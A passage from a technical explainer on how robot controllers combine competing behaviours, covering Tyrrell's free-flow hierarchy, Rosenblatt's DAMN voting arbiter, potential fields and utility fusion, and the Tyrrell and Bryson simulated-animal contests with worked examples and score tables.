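His first version mostly added the inputs, and the animal spent all its time walking and never ate, drank or mated. Almost every need can be a reason to go somewhere, so the nodes for moving in each direction received support from many parts of the network, while a node such as "eat fruit" received it from far fewer. The network also gave walking towards food about the same value as eating it.

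Tyrrell first dealt with the second problem. He added two penalties for actions that only prepare for a benefit, one for the delay before the benefit arrives and one for the chance that it never does. Walking towards a remembered water source, for example, carries an uncertainty penalty because a predator might interrupt the trip. But he set the penalties too high, and a very hungry animal would now ignore food it could clearly see a short distance away. Movement also still received a lot of support from tasks without penalties.

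The remaining fault was the addition itself. Tyrrell gives two reasons why a sum overstates the value of an action. The first is that several sources of support can come from the same need. If an animal sees food to the west, remembers more food further west, and has unexplored land in that direction too, hunger is counted three times in favour of going west. Yet once the animal has eaten the first meal, it may not need the rest.

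The second reason concerns support from different needs. A mate, a pool and some shade might all lie to the north-east. But courting, mating and drinking take time, and before the animal uses the shade, something will probably interrupt it, or it may cool down anyway. Going north-east is therefore worth much less than the three benefits added together.

A node can't correct for any of this because it receives only numbers. It treats three inputs of 0.3 the same way whether they come from one need or from three. This is a drawback of making the nodes so simple.

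Tyrrell's solution was a rule that relies mainly on the strongest input of each kind. In outline:

score = (strongest support + *α* × total support) + (strongest objection + *β* × total objections)

Objections are negative numbers here, and *α* and *β* are fairly small constants. Suppose eating has one support of 0.8 and walking west has three supports of 0.3 each. A plain sum favours walking, by 0.9 to 0.8. If *α* is 0.1, eating scores 0.88 and walking scores 0.39.

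With this rule and milder penalties, the animal behaved competently, and this version did best of all the designs Tyrrell tested. But he called the method of combining preferences "something of a fudge" and the sizes of the penalties "somewhat arbitrary", and he suggested that each node might eventually need its own function.

### What the new rule does to compromises

Tyrrell recommended free-flow hierarchies largely because they can find compromise actions, but his rule makes some of them much harder to select. It stops three weak reasons for walking from beating one strong reason for eating, and it also stops two fairly good scores from beating one excellent score. In the hall with three doorways, the left and right doorways each score 1.0 + *α* and the middle one scores 0.7 + 1.4*α*. The middle wins only if *α* is greater than 0.75, which is not a small constant. If *α* is 0.1, the left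 and right doorways tie at 1.1 and the middle scores 0.84.

The compromise, the middle doorway, wins again if the behaviours use negative scores. Suppose the directness behaviour gives the right doorway -1.0 instead of 0, because it leads the wrong way, and the other behaviour gives the crowded left doorway -1.0. With *α* and *β* both at 0.1, the left and right doorways now score 0 and the middle still scores 0.84. The middle would still win if each -1.0 were only -0.25.

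So under Tyrrell's rule, the robot's choice can depend on whether the designer scores an option that is useless to a behaviour as zero or as a negative number. Under a plain sum, the middle doorway wins either way. Anyone trying to predict what the robot will do has to check how each behaviour scores the options that don't help it, which is easy to overlook because designers tend to put their effort into scoring the good ones.

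The rule also stops many weak preferences from outweighing one strong objection. Suppose ten behaviours each score an action at 0.2 and one that detects cliffs scores it at -1.0. A plain sum gives +1.0, so the robot may well go ahead, while Tyrrell's rule gives -0.7. Likewise, ten mild objections will not outweigh one strong reason to act.

### Reading the network

A free-flow hierarchy is in one way much easier to trace than the networks in Brooks's early robots, because information flows only downwards. Bryson notes that subsumption allows loops within a layer, although they seldom occur in practice, whereas in Tyrrell's hierarchy the influence between any two behaviours has a clear direction. An engineer can work down the network once from the sensor values to the command, with no override timers to follow. The same inputs always give the same result, though some inputs depend on the past,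 such as where the animal remembers seeing water or how long ago it last looked around for predators.

The losing actions keep their scores, so the engineer can also see from a log why each one lost and how close it came. These margins help the engineer check how firm a prediction is. With plain addition, the middle doorway wins by 0.4. If the engineer adds a third behaviour whose scores for the three doorways differ by less than 0.4, the robot will still go through the middle. If the new behaviour gives the left doorway 0.5 and the others nothing, the robot will go left.

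The example also shows that the effects of a new behaviour are harder to predict in a free-flow network. A new layer in a subsumption network affects the old ones only through its overrides, which an engineer can list. In a free-flow network, every new behaviour that scores the doorways changes their totals, and it can change the robot's course even if it is far too weak to take control by itself. The only way to find out whether it does is to recalculate the totals for all the situations that matter.

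Tyrrell's network also has many weights to tune. Bryson reproduces a drawing of a part that covers only mating, sleeping in the den and keeping clean, and even that part has about a dozen negative weights, from -0.01 to -0.30. Tyrrell tuned such values until the whole animal did well, so a weight of -0.05 is a setting that worked alongside all the others, not a fact about the value of sleep. Bryson argues that considering everything at once may not be worth this much complexity, and prefers a controller that handles one need at a time and lets urgent ones interrupt.

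The command at one moment also doesn't determine what the animal will do over the next hour. Tyrrell admitted that little in the network keeps the animal at a task. Nearby things produce stronger signals than distant ones, which helps the animal finish walking to a pool it has almost reached. But as it drinks, its thirst falls, and another need can take over before it has had enough.

The hardest thing to judge from the network is whether a compromise makes sense. If the options in the doorway table were speeds, one behaviour might score *fast* at 1.0, *medium* at 0.7 and *stop* at 0 because the goal is far away, while the other scores *fast* at 0, *medium* at 0.7 and *stop* at 1.0 because an obstacle is close. The totals would be the same as before, and the robot would drive at the obstacle at medium speed. Kaminka describes this failure and lists some repairs, such as adjusting the weights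 or redefining "fast" as something slower. The mistake is in the obstacle behaviour's score of 0.7 for *medium*, not in the addition, and an engineer has to know the robot's stopping distance to see it.

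## Combining commands by votes, forces and utilities

Rosenblatt's DAMN (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation) has far fewer parts than Tyrrell's network, with just a handful of whole behaviours and one central arbiter. According to *DAMN*, engineers used the architecture to combine road following, cross-country driving, map-based routes and remote control by a human operator, mostly on Carnegie Mellon University's self-driving Navlab vehicles.

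Anyone who has the scores and the weights can calculate DAMN's next command with simple arithmetic. Judging how much that command depends on the weights is harder, and it is easy to conclude more from Rosenblatt's own evidence on this than it supports.

### From votes to a steering command

The options in DAMN are arcs, which are paths of constant curvature that start at the vehicle. Curvature is one divided by the turning radius. Stentz and Hebert (1994), in *A Complete Navigation System for Goal Acquisition in Unknown Environments*, used 51 arcs on the Navlab II, a converted army Humvee. The curvatures ran from -0.125 to +0.125 per metre in steps of 0.005, so the tightest turn on either side had a radius of 8 metres. Neighbouring arcs near the middle of the range are about 25 centimetres apart at ten metres from the vehicle.

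Each behaviour gives every arc a vote between -1 and +1, using a rule its designer chose. The obstacle behaviour votes for clear arcs and against arcs that lead to a collision, more strongly the sooner the collision would come. It votes mildly against arcs that would narrowly miss an obstacle. A simple goal-seeking behaviour calculates the turn it needs and spreads its votes in a bell curve around it. ALVINN, a neural network that steered from camera images, already scored a range of turns, so engineers only had to convert its scores to DAMN's set of arcs.

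The arbiter then does four things:

1. It multiplies each behaviour's votes by that behaviour's weight, adds them up arc by arc, and divides by the sum of the weights.
2. It smooths the totals by blending each arc's total with those of its neighbours.
3. It finds the arc with the highest smoothed total.
4. It fits a parabola through that total and the ones on either side, and sends the curvature at the parabola's peak to the steering.

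In one of Rosenblatt's examples, one behaviour's votes peak at a curvature of 0.040 and another's at 0, which is straight ahead. The weighted sum is highest at 0.035, and after smoothing and interpolation the steering receives 0.033. Smoothing and interpolation stop the wheels from jerking between a few fixed positions. With 51 arcs, interpolation changes the command only slightly, because the peak of the parabola it uses lies within half a step of the winning arc. At a distance of 10 metres, this shifts the path sideways by at most about 12 centimetres.

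Smoothing can matter more, because it favours wide openings over narrow ones. Suppose one arc has a total of 0.9 but lies between two arcs at -1, while elsewhere three neighbouring arcs each have 0.5. If each smoothed total is half the arc's own total plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the narrow gap drops to -0.05 and the middle of the wide opening stays at 0.5. The vehicle takes the wide opening even if every behaviour gave the gap a higher vote. A driver would probably do the same, but someone using only the unsmoothed totals would predict the wrong turn.

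The result also depends on how often each behaviour votes. An obstacle behaviour might vote ten times a second and a route planner once every ten seconds, and the arbiter uses each behaviour's latest votes until new ones arrive. At 2 metres a second, the vehicle would travel 20 metres on one set of the planner's votes. Since the arcs start at the vehicle, a vote for a sharp left that made sense before a junction still counts after the vehicle has passed it. Stentz and Hebert's planner voted every half second, so the vehicle travelled no more than about a metre between votes.

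### Speed by the lowest limit

At first DAMN set the vehicle's speed by multiplying its top speed by the winning arc's total. With a top speed of 2 metres a second and a total of 0.725, the vehicle would drive at 1.45 metres a second. As a side effect, a behaviour could slow the vehicle without influencing its choice of turn. If an engineer added a behaviour that voted 0 for every arc, with half the combined weight of the others, every total would fall by a third and the vehicle would slow to 0.97 metres a second.

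Rosenblatt replaced this rule with a separate speed arbiter. Each speed behaviour submits the highest speed that satisfies its own constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest. On flat ground, for example, the highest speed at which a vehicle can follow a curve without sliding is

*v* = √(*μg*/*κ*)

where *μ* is the friction between tyre and ground, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *κ* is the curvature. If *μ* is 0.5, the limit on the tightest arc is about 6.3 metres a second. The limit for tipping over has the same form, but in place of *μ* it uses the distance from the vehicle's centre of gravity to its wheels, divided by the height of the centre of gravity. If that ratio is 1, the limit is about 8.9 metres a second. If an obstacle behaviour allows only 3, the vehicle drives at 3.

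With this rule, no amount of support for driving fast can override a limit. The obstacle behaviour that scored *medium* at 0.7 in the last example would have to submit a speed at which the robot could still stop. The effect of adding a speed behaviour is also easy to predict, because the new behaviour can only slow the vehicle down or leave its speed unchanged. However, one faulty behaviour that submits 0 will stop the vehicle, whatever the others submit.

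The two arbiters depend on each other, because many speed behaviours read the turn that the steering arbiter has just chosen, and some steering behaviours read the current speed. For example, at 8 metres a second with *μ* at 0.5, any turn with a radius of less than about 13 metres would make the vehicle slide, so a steering behaviour votes against those arcs. The steering arbiter picks a gentler one, and the speed behaviours that read it don't vote to slow down. Unless some other behaviour lowers the speed, the vehicle never slows down and turns sharply, even if that would have been best.

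### Five turns and a break-even weight

Suppose a vehicle choosing among only five arcs has a goal straight ahead and an obstacle nearby. The last three columns give the weighted totals when avoidance has a weight of 0.4, 0.75 or 0.9 and goal seeking has the remaining weight.

| Turn | Goal seeking | Avoidance | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.75 | Total at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | -0.5 | -1.0 | -0.70 | -0.875 | -0.95 |
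| Soft left | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | **0.725** | **0.77** |
| Straight | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.68** | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Soft right | -0.5 | -1.0 | -0.70 | -0.875 | -0.95 |
| Hard right | -1.0 | 0.3 | -0.48 | -0.025 | 0.17 |

Both behaviours score soft left above hard left, soft right and hard right, so with any positive weights, only soft left or straight can have the highest total.

If avoidance has weight *w*, soft left scores 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 - *w*), which is 0.5 + 0.3*w*. Straight scores 0.2*w* + (1 - *w*), which is 1 - 0.8*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.455. The vehicle turns softly left if *w* is above that value and drives straight on if it is below.

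The break-even weight is more useful than the winning turn for predicting what the vehicle will do, because it shows how far the weights could move before a different turn won. Here avoidance could lose more than a third of its weight of 0.75 and soft left would still win. Smoothing with the same quarter, half and quarter shares wouldn't change the break-even weight, but it would cut soft left's lead from 0.325 to about 0.08.

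Adding a behaviour can push the vehicle past the break-even point even if the existing behaviours are unchanged. Rosenblatt claims that engineers can add behaviours to DAMN without modifying the existing ones, "thus preserving their established functionality". Suppose an engineer adds a behaviour that follows a planned route, with a weight of 0.75, and it votes exactly as goal seeking does in this situation. The weights now add up to 1.75, so avoidance's share falls from 0.75 to about 0.43, and the vehicle goes straight. As with Brooks's layers, the existing code stays the same, but the vehicle may no longer behave as it did. A *mode manager*, a module that changes the weights during a mission, can have the same effect.

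### Two settings that both worked

Rosenblatt reported that the vehicle reached its goals and avoided obstacles with obstacle avoidance weighted at 0.75 and goal seeking at 0.25, and also with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This might suggest that the weights hardly matter.

The five-turn example shows one reason for the result. The vehicle's choice changes at a weight of 0.455, and at 0.4 it goes straight on. Both settings are well above 0.455, so the vehicle makes the same choice under both. Comparing them therefore can't reveal where the choice changes, or whether it does.

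Nor do the two settings always agree with each other. A detour beats a direct arc when

avoidance weight × detour's lead in avoidance votes > goal weight × direct arc's lead in goal votes

Avoidance outweighs goal seeking by 3 to 1 in one setting and 9 to 1 in the other, so the two settings lead to different turns whenever the direct arc's lead in goal votes is between three and nine times the detour's lead in avoidance votes. For instance, avoidance might score the detour at 0.5 and the direct arc at 0.3, while goal seeking scores them at 0 and 1.0. With weights of 0.75 for avoidance and 0.25 for goal seeking, the direct arc wins by 0.475 to 0.375. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the detour wins by 0.45 to 0.37.

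In that case avoidance gives both arcs a positive vote, so the vehicle probably gets past the obstacle on either one, though at a different distance. Reaching the goal without hitting anything is a coarse measure, since two controllers can both do it by quite different routes. Rosenblatt's result is good evidence that engineers didn't have to tune the weights finely to get a working vehicle, but weak evidence about which way the vehicle would turn at a given spot.

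Stentz and Hebert tested the 0.9 and 0.1 setting on the Navlab II at a slag heap near their campus, with no map to start from. The avoidance module, SMARTY, found obstacles with a laser rangefinder. The goal-seeking module was D\*, a planner that could recalculate the shortest route whenever SMARTY sent new information. In one trial the vehicle covered 1,410 metres, drove into and out of a dead end, went around a plateau and reached a goal on the road behind it. People took over the steering six times, three times to reverse, which DAMN could not do, and three times to avoid water or mud, which the laser detected poorly.

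The low weight on goal seeking did so little harm in the trial partly because D\* also avoided obstacles, using its own map. It voted -1 for any arc that ended on an obstacle, and it assigned five times the normal crossing cost to ground within 8 metres of one. Both modules therefore steered the vehicle away from obstacles much of the time, so moving weight from one to the other changed less than it would have if D\* had used only the direction of the goal. For the remaining arcs, D\* gave the lowest-cost route +1 and the highest-cost route 0, however small the difference, so its votes may not be comparable with SMARTY's.

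When the two disagreed, SMARTY usually prevailed, as the weights would suggest. In the first dead end, D\* appeared to favour squeezing past the obstacles over driving back out, but SMARTY's votes outweighed those of D\*. SMARTY also controlled most of the steering among small trees.

But in a second dead end, SMARTY detected obstacles in every direction and voted equally against every arc. A behaviour that gives every arc the same vote has no effect on which arc wins, whatever its weight. D\*, with a weight of 0.1, therefore determined the choice despite SMARTY's 0.9. D\* favoured reversing, but that was not among the options, so it voted for a hard left or a hard right. Someone backed the vehicle out by hand.

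For the same reason, -1 is not strictly a veto, although Stentz and Hebert call it one. With the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, an arc that SMARTY scores at -1 could still win if SMARTY scored every other arc below about -0.78. With 0.75 and 0.25, the threshold would be -0.33, so the risk is larger. *Situation Awareness for Tactical Driving*, a thesis that applied voting to manoeuvres such as lane changes in simulated traffic, kept vetoes as a separate kind of message alongside votes. With a true veto, the vehicle never chooses a forbidden action, whatever its total, but the designer has to decide what the vehicle does when every action is vetoed.

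### Adding forces instead

Many robots combine commands by adding them as vectors. The roboticist Oussama Khatib developed one such method, the *potential field*, for robot arms and mobile robots in the 1980s. The goal pulls on the robot like a spring, each obstacle pushes it away, and the robot moves in the direction of the total force. Brooks's Feelforce module was a simple version in which obstacles pushed the robot but no goal pulled it.

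Arkin's *Motor Schema-Based Mobile Robot Navigation* presents a way of building whole controllers from this idea. A *motor schema* is a behaviour that runs as a separate process, paired with a perceptual process that supplies the sensor information it needs. Each schema outputs one vector, whose direction is where the robot should go and whose length is how fast. The controller adds the vectors, usually after multiplying each by a weight, and the sum sets the steering and speed. Arkin tested the method in simulation and on a real robot.

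A vector can represent only one recommended motion and its strength, so adding vectors can produce a bad compromise. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post. One behaviour commands 30 degrees left at 1 metre a second because the planned route goes that way, and another commands 30 degrees right at the same speed because there is more space on that side. The sideways components cancel, and the average command sends the robot straight ahead into the post at 0.87 metres a second. This is worse for both behaviours than either swerve.

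*DAMN* presents voting as a way to satisfy several goals "without the need to average commands". In the same situation the two behaviours might vote as follows:

| Turn | Follow route | Find space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Straight | -1.0 | -1.0 | -2.0 |
| Right | 0.5 | 1.0 | **1.5** |

If every behaviour scores one option below another, the lower-scored option cannot have the highest total before smoothing. Adding the behaviours' commands as vectors does not rule out such an option.

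But voting prevents the collision only because both behaviours gave straight ahead a low score. Suppose they had used bell curves instead, as DAMN's simple goal-seeking behaviour does, with one centred on a curvature of -0.04 and the other on +0.04. Two equal bell curves add up to a single peak midway between them if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest total would be at exactly 0, straight ahead. With 0.03, the sum would have two peaks and the robot would take one side or the other. The same merging is harmless in Rosenblatt's example, where peaks at 0 and 0.040 gave a command of 0.033. To predict whether a robot that uses voting will avoid the collision, we need to check that at least one behaviour votes against the dangerous middle, or that the bell curves are narrow enough to produce separate peaks.

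Adding arrows has other known faults. In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) trace some of them to the principle itself. Engineers kept using the method partly because it takes little computation, even for machines with many joints. A car needs votes on 51 turns, but a robot arm with seven joints and 51 options for each would need votes on nearly 900 billion combinations. Adding arrows with seven components, one for each joint, takes almost no time.

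### Scoring places instead of turns

When behaviours vote on turns, each one depends on how the vehicle steers. The obstacle behaviour has to work out where each arc leads, and it does this as if the vehicle would follow the arc exactly and at once. But steering takes time to respond, and the votes go out of date as the vehicle moves.

Rosenblatt's later scheme, *utility fusion*, has the behaviours score outcomes, such as the vehicle being at a particular place. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation*, a project page, the arbiter keeps these scores on a local map and uses the map to evaluate the possible actions. Rosenblatt (2000), in *Optimal selection of uncertain actions by maximizing expected utility*, adds that behaviours also report how uncertain they are. The arbiter then chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*,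 the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, with each score counted in proportion to its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × U(*s*)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is an outcome, P is the probability of that outcome if the vehicle takes the action, and U is the combined score from the behaviours.

Suppose a vehicle can drive through a narrow gap or take a detour. The behaviours score the far side of the gap at 8, the end of the detour at 5, and hitting a post at -30. Because its steering is loose, the vehicle would hit a post in 20 per cent of attempts at the gap and 2 per cent of detours.

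- Gap: 0.8 × 8 - 0.2 × 30 = 0.4
- Detour: 0.98 × 5 - 0.02 × 30 = 4.3

The vehicle takes the detour. If a mechanic tightens the steering so that the vehicle would hit a post in only 1 per cent of attempts, the gap scores 7.62 and the vehicle chooses it instead, though its behaviours and the scores and weights they use have not changed.

The main advantage of scoring places is that a slow behaviour's output goes out of date more slowly, because a score for a rock still applies after the vehicle has moved a metre. The arbiter can also allow for delay by predicting where the vehicle will be when a steering command takes effect. Only the arbiter needs a model of how the vehicle moves, so the same obstacle behaviour could run on a truck or a submarine.

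Anyone trying to predict the vehicle's choices also needs that model. Two vehicles with identical behaviours and weights can take different routes because one steers more accurately, or because its arbiter uses a model in which it does. Command voting scatters similar assumptions across the behaviours, which is arguably worse because nobody can look them up in one place.

Some behaviours also fit the scheme badly. A limit to prevent tipping over depends on speed and curvature together, so it can't be expressed by rating places on the map. ALVINN scored turns directly from a camera image, without working out where they led.

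Rosenblatt reported that the utility map made the system significantly more stable in experiments. That fits the reasoning about delay, since a vehicle that steers on outdated votes tends to turn too late and then overcorrect. It doesn't show that the vehicle chose better destinations or balanced its tasks better, because a vehicle can steer steadily towards a poor destination. Utility fusion didn't displace other methods even in Rosenblatt's own later work. *A behavior-based architecture for autonomous underwater exploration* (Rosenblatt, Williams and Durrant-Whyte, 2002) describes a small submarine called Oberon that followed paths, held its depth and avoided obstacles. Oberon could combine its behaviours by either utility fusion or fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with degrees of truth.

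### Fusion in current robots

The helm that Benjamin teaches for uncrewed boats closely resembles DAMN, as it also picks the option with the highest weighted total. By 2010 the software had run for several hundred hours in the water.

Unlike DAMN, the helm chooses heading and speed together, which avoids the mismatched pairs that Kaminka warns about. A boat may be able to avoid a ferry either by holding its course and slowing down or by turning away at full speed. If separate arbiters took the heading from the first plan and the speed from the second, the boat would carry straight on at full speed. A behaviour that scores heading and speed as a pair can give this combination a very low score and both safe combinations high scores. DAMN reduced the problem by passing the chosen turn to its speed behaviours, which would slow the boat down in this case, but the steering arbiter would already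 have ruled out turning away.

For robot arms, the descendants of potential fields include *Riemannian motion policies*, which appeared in 2018. Each behaviour outputs an acceleration, as a force field would, along with a matrix that specifies how much that acceleration should count in each direction. The controller combines them with

*a* = (Σ *M*ᵢ)⁻¹ Σ *M*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the acceleration from behaviour *i* and *M*ᵢ is its matrix. If the matrices were ordinary numbers, this would be a weighted average.

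Suppose a robot hand is moving forward along a wall on its right. The goal behaviour calls for 1 unit of acceleration forward and none sideways, with a weight of 1 in both directions. The wall behaviour calls for 2 units to the left and none forward. If the wall behaviour has a single weight of 9, the weighted average is 0.1 forward and 1.8 to the left, so the hand loses most of its forward acceleration even though the wall is beside it. A matrix lets the wall behaviour have a weight of 9 sideways and 0 forward. The result is then 1 forward and 1.8 to the left, so the hand moves away from the wall and keeps all of its forward acceleration.

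To predict what such an arm will do, we need each behaviour's acceleration and matrix. The matrices often change with position, so that the wall behaviour has no effect until the hand is close to the wall. Later extensions include geometric fabrics and RMPflow, which converts between the coordinates of the hand, the elbow and the joints so that an engineer can write each behaviour in whichever coordinates suit it.

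The matrices don't solve the problem of the post. If one behaviour commands a swerve to the left and another commands an equal swerve to the right, with the same sideways weight, the sideways accelerations still cancel out. The formula finds the acceleration that minimises the total weighted squared distance from the commanded accelerations. Votes can have a separate peak on each side of the post, but this total has a single lowest point whatever matrices are chosen. An engineer who builds an arm with this formula has to choose a side of the post before the behaviours produce their accelerations, for example by having a planner choose the route.

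## Choosing between overriding and fusing: the simulation contests

Engineers can calculate what a scheme based on votes or forces will do with given scores, but to choose between schemes they have to compare them on the same task. In 1993 Tyrrell tested several schemes in a simulated animal, and the controller that fused preferences performed best. In 2000 Bryson tested a controller that attends to one need at a time in the same simulator, and it beat Tyrrell's winning controller in three of four worlds.

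Both sets of scores come from thousands of simulated lives, so chance explains little of them. But each contest changed several things at once, so it is doubtful that we can learn anything from the scores about fusing and overriding in general.

### The animal and its score

Tyrrell's animal lives on a grid and chooses one of 35 actions at each step. It faces 14 problems at once, from hunger and thirst to cliffs, cold and losing its way back to the den. Its senses are poor, so it often misses a predator or perceives one that isn't there. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies, so food, safety, shelter and grooming count only because they keep it alive long enough to mate.

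He ran each mechanism for about 1,650 lives in each of four worlds. Besides the standard world, there were three variants in which he altered the animal's perception, its sense of where it was, or how demanding and reliable its actions were. He needed so many lives because luck plays a large part. In the standard world the best mechanism averaged 8.09 matings, with a standard deviation of 7.06. Its lead over a rival that averaged 6.69 would reach twice the standard error of the difference only after about 180 lives of each.

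Five mechanisms took part:

- Drives: each need has a strength, which depends on the animal's internal state and on what it perceives. The strongest need determines the action and the others have no effect.
- Winner-take-all hierarchy: the controller picks one winner at each level, from broad needs down to single actions.
- Lorenz's model: each need is like a tank that fills while the need goes unmet and empties when the animal acts on it.
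- Maes's network: activation spreads between actions that make one another possible. Pattie Maes, an artificial intelligence researcher, designed it.
- The extended Rosenblatt and Payton network: the free-flow hierarchy, with Tyrrell's own combining rule and his penalties for delay and uncertainty.

| Mechanism | Standard | Altered perception | Altered navigation | Altered actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
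| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Winner-take-all hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The table omits subsumption because Tyrrell regarded it as a way of building many different schemes rather than a single scheme he could test. The drives model and the winner-take-all hierarchy are the closest to it, since in both, one need shuts out the rest. But which need wins depends on how strong each one is at that moment, whereas the wiring of Brooks's first robot fixed which modules could override which others. The table is therefore not evidence that fusing works better than subsumption.

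### Two designs that tuning couldn't rescue

Tyrrell spent about the same time tuning each mechanism. He fixed small faults in all of them but did not change their central ideas, which were the problem in two cases.

In Lorenz's model, hunger controls how fast the tank fills, not how full it is. Over time the tank's level can stop matching the animal's hunger, so that a well-fed animal has a full tank and a starving one has a nearly empty tank. Tyrrell couldn't find settings that kept the level in line with hunger, partly because food gets easier to find as the animal learns its surroundings. Although this animal mated about a third as often as the winner, he thought its behaviour looked more single-minded and purposeful than any other's, so an observer would have found it the easiest of the five to credit with a goal.

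Maes's network works backwards from needs. Each action has a list of conditions it requires and a list of conditions it brings about. Hunger directly activates only the eating actions. If there is no food within reach, they pass activation back to "approach food", which passes it on to "explore" if there is no food in sight. The process repeats until an action whose required conditions hold has more activation than a threshold, which falls by a tenth after each failed round.

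Suppose the three eating actions (for cereal, fruit and prey) each pass back 0.6. If "approach food" adds them up, the total is 1.8, which counts the same hunger three times. Dividing by the number of inputs brings it back to 0.6. But if "explore" receives 0.6 from each of hunger, thirst and the urge to mate, dividing also gives 0.6, even though exploring would serve three needs. No single division rule suits both cases, because an action, like a node in the free-flow network, receives only numbers and not their sources. Tyrrell ended up averaging the divided and undivided values.

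A worse fault remained, which appears when an equally hungry and thirsty animal is standing in water with food a few squares away. "Drink" is possible and receives the same amount of activation in each round. "Eat" isn't possible yet, so it and "approach food" keep raising each other's activation. Within five rounds "approach food" overtakes "drink", so if the network takes that long to settle, the animal walks away from the water.

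Maes had reported good results on planning problems, and she might have built a better version for this simulator. But both faults come from her decision to pass needs back through the final action, so no choice of weights would fix them. Tyrrell trusted failures he could explain in this way more than differences between scores. He compared the simulator to a canary in a coal mine, because a poor result probably indicates a fault but someone should still check.

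### One set of needs, four results

With the original version of the Rosenblatt and Payton network, the animal did nothing but walk and scored zero in every life. Tyrrell attributes this to the network not favouring actions that satisfy a need over actions that only prepare to satisfy one.

With his new combining rule but no penalties on preparatory actions, the score was still zero. The animal began to mate only when he used the rule and the penalties together.

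| How the network combines preferences | Penalties on preparatory actions | Matings in the standard world |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly plain addition | None | 0 |
| Strongest input plus a small share of the rest | None | 0 |
| Strongest input plus a small share of the rest | Mild | 8.09 |
| Strongest positive input only, objections ignored | Mild | 6.69 |

The bottom row shows the winner-take-all hierarchy. Tyrrell built it from the same nodes and lower-level connections as the extended network, so comparing the two is the closest his thesis comes to a direct test of fusing against overriding. He concluded that the test favoured fusing.

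The test doesn't isolate the effect of compromise actions, though, because he also changed two other things. He gave the top-level needs different strengths, taken from the drives model, because he had tuned the original strengths for a network that combines preferences. He also removed every negative preference, although a winner-take-all controller could keep those, for instance by ruling out any square with a cliff before choosing a direction. So the lead of 1.40 matings might come from compromise actions, from negative preferences against dangerous actions, or from better-tuned needs.

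The fused network's lead also varies widely between worlds. Nearly two-thirds of the difference between the two averages comes from the world with altered actions, where the fused network scored 13.38 against 7.79. In the world with altered perception, the scores were 3.61 and 3.48, a gap about as large as its standard error. Weighing every need at once may help less when the animal can barely see its surroundings.

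### Bryson's rematch

Bryson's controller, Edmund, is essentially a list of tasks in order of priority, each with a trigger. On every cycle the program starts at the top and works on the first task whose trigger holds, sometimes by following a short fixed sequence of actions. Fleeing from predators comes first and mating second, followed by going home at dusk, looking around for predators, eating and drinking, and sleeping. After the animal looks around, the program skips that task for at least five cycles so that the tasks below it can run. This fixed order is closer to Brooks's overrides than anything in the 1993 contest was.

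She wrote the program in about six days over three weeks. The first version only pursued mates. It lived for less than half a day on average but still mated slightly more than twice, far more than Maes's network and almost as often as Lorenz's model. Adding the other tasks brought the score to about 65 per cent of the fused network's.

She then watched the animal step by step. Cats often killed it while it froze to avoid being noticed, so she stopped it from freezing when the predator was a cat. It sometimes explored so far that it couldn't find its den at nightfall, so she added a rule that sent it towards home whenever it was getting lost. Finally, she tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 trials and retested the best sets for 800 lives each. The best set raised the average score by 25 per cent.

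She also ran both controllers in versions of the four worlds with much less food. The starting supply of fruit, for example, ranged from 5 to 35, instead of 50 to 81.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Fused network, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Fused network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | **9.12** | 8.09 | **8.17** | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | **4.02** | 3.61 | **3.56** | 2.46 |
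| Altered navigation | **9.67** | 8.16 | **10.79** | 4.56 |
| Altered actions | 11.23 | **13.38** | 10.74 | **12.53** |

The difference within each world is statistically significant. With normal food, however, Edmund's wins and its one loss nearly cancel out. The averages over the four worlds are 8.51 and 8.31, a difference Bryson reports as not statistically significant.

When food was made scarce in the standard world, the fused network lost 41 per cent of its score and Edmund only 10 per cent. This may be because the network's weights all have to balance against one another, and Tyrrell set them in a world with plenty of food. If the animal is hungry much more often, hunger affects the totals for many actions. In Edmund, eating stays below fleeing and mating on the priority list however hungry the animal gets. Bryson didn't test this explanation, and the fused network lost very little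 in the world with altered actions.

Edmund's settings weren't ideal either. In the world with altered navigation, it mated more often when food was scarce, 10.79 times against 9.67. That would make sense if it had been wasting time on grazing, which Bryson suspected while trying to improve its score in the world with altered actions. She found from the simulator's code that running and mating used much less energy in that world, but Edmund still lost after she adjusted it to suit.

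### What the 26 thresholds leave out

Bryson's best argument is that Edmund had 26 thresholds while the fused network had 264 weights. The ratio is similar if we leave out the values that needed little thought. All but six of Edmund's thresholds were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and all but 75 of the network's weights were 1 or -1.

However, counting numbers misses part of Edmund's design, which is in the order of the list and in ordinary program code. Early versions kept running into cliffs and other animals while chasing mates, so Bryson made the routine that picks the direction of the chase account for these dangers. This added a small amount of fusion, much like Brooks's Avoid module, to a controller that otherwise handles one task at a time.

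Edmund therefore suggests that an engineer can use fusion only to choose a direction, where several considerations affect the same choice, and settle the rest by priority. It is only weak evidence for doing without fusion altogether.

### Authors, simulator and score

In both contests, the winning mechanism was the one the experimenter had designed or extended. This does not necessarily mean that anyone cheated, because people understand their own designs better, notice more ways to improve them, and are less inclined to stop working on them while they are losing.

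Bryson ran Tyrrell's own code for the fused network, rather than a copy that she might have built badly, and reproduced his scores. She argues that both approaches had a fair chance because each one's designer also built its controller for the animal. But she concedes that she had a target to beat, and Tyrrell didn't get to reply with an improved network. The gain from her random search was also about twice Edmund's final lead of 13 per cent in the standard world.

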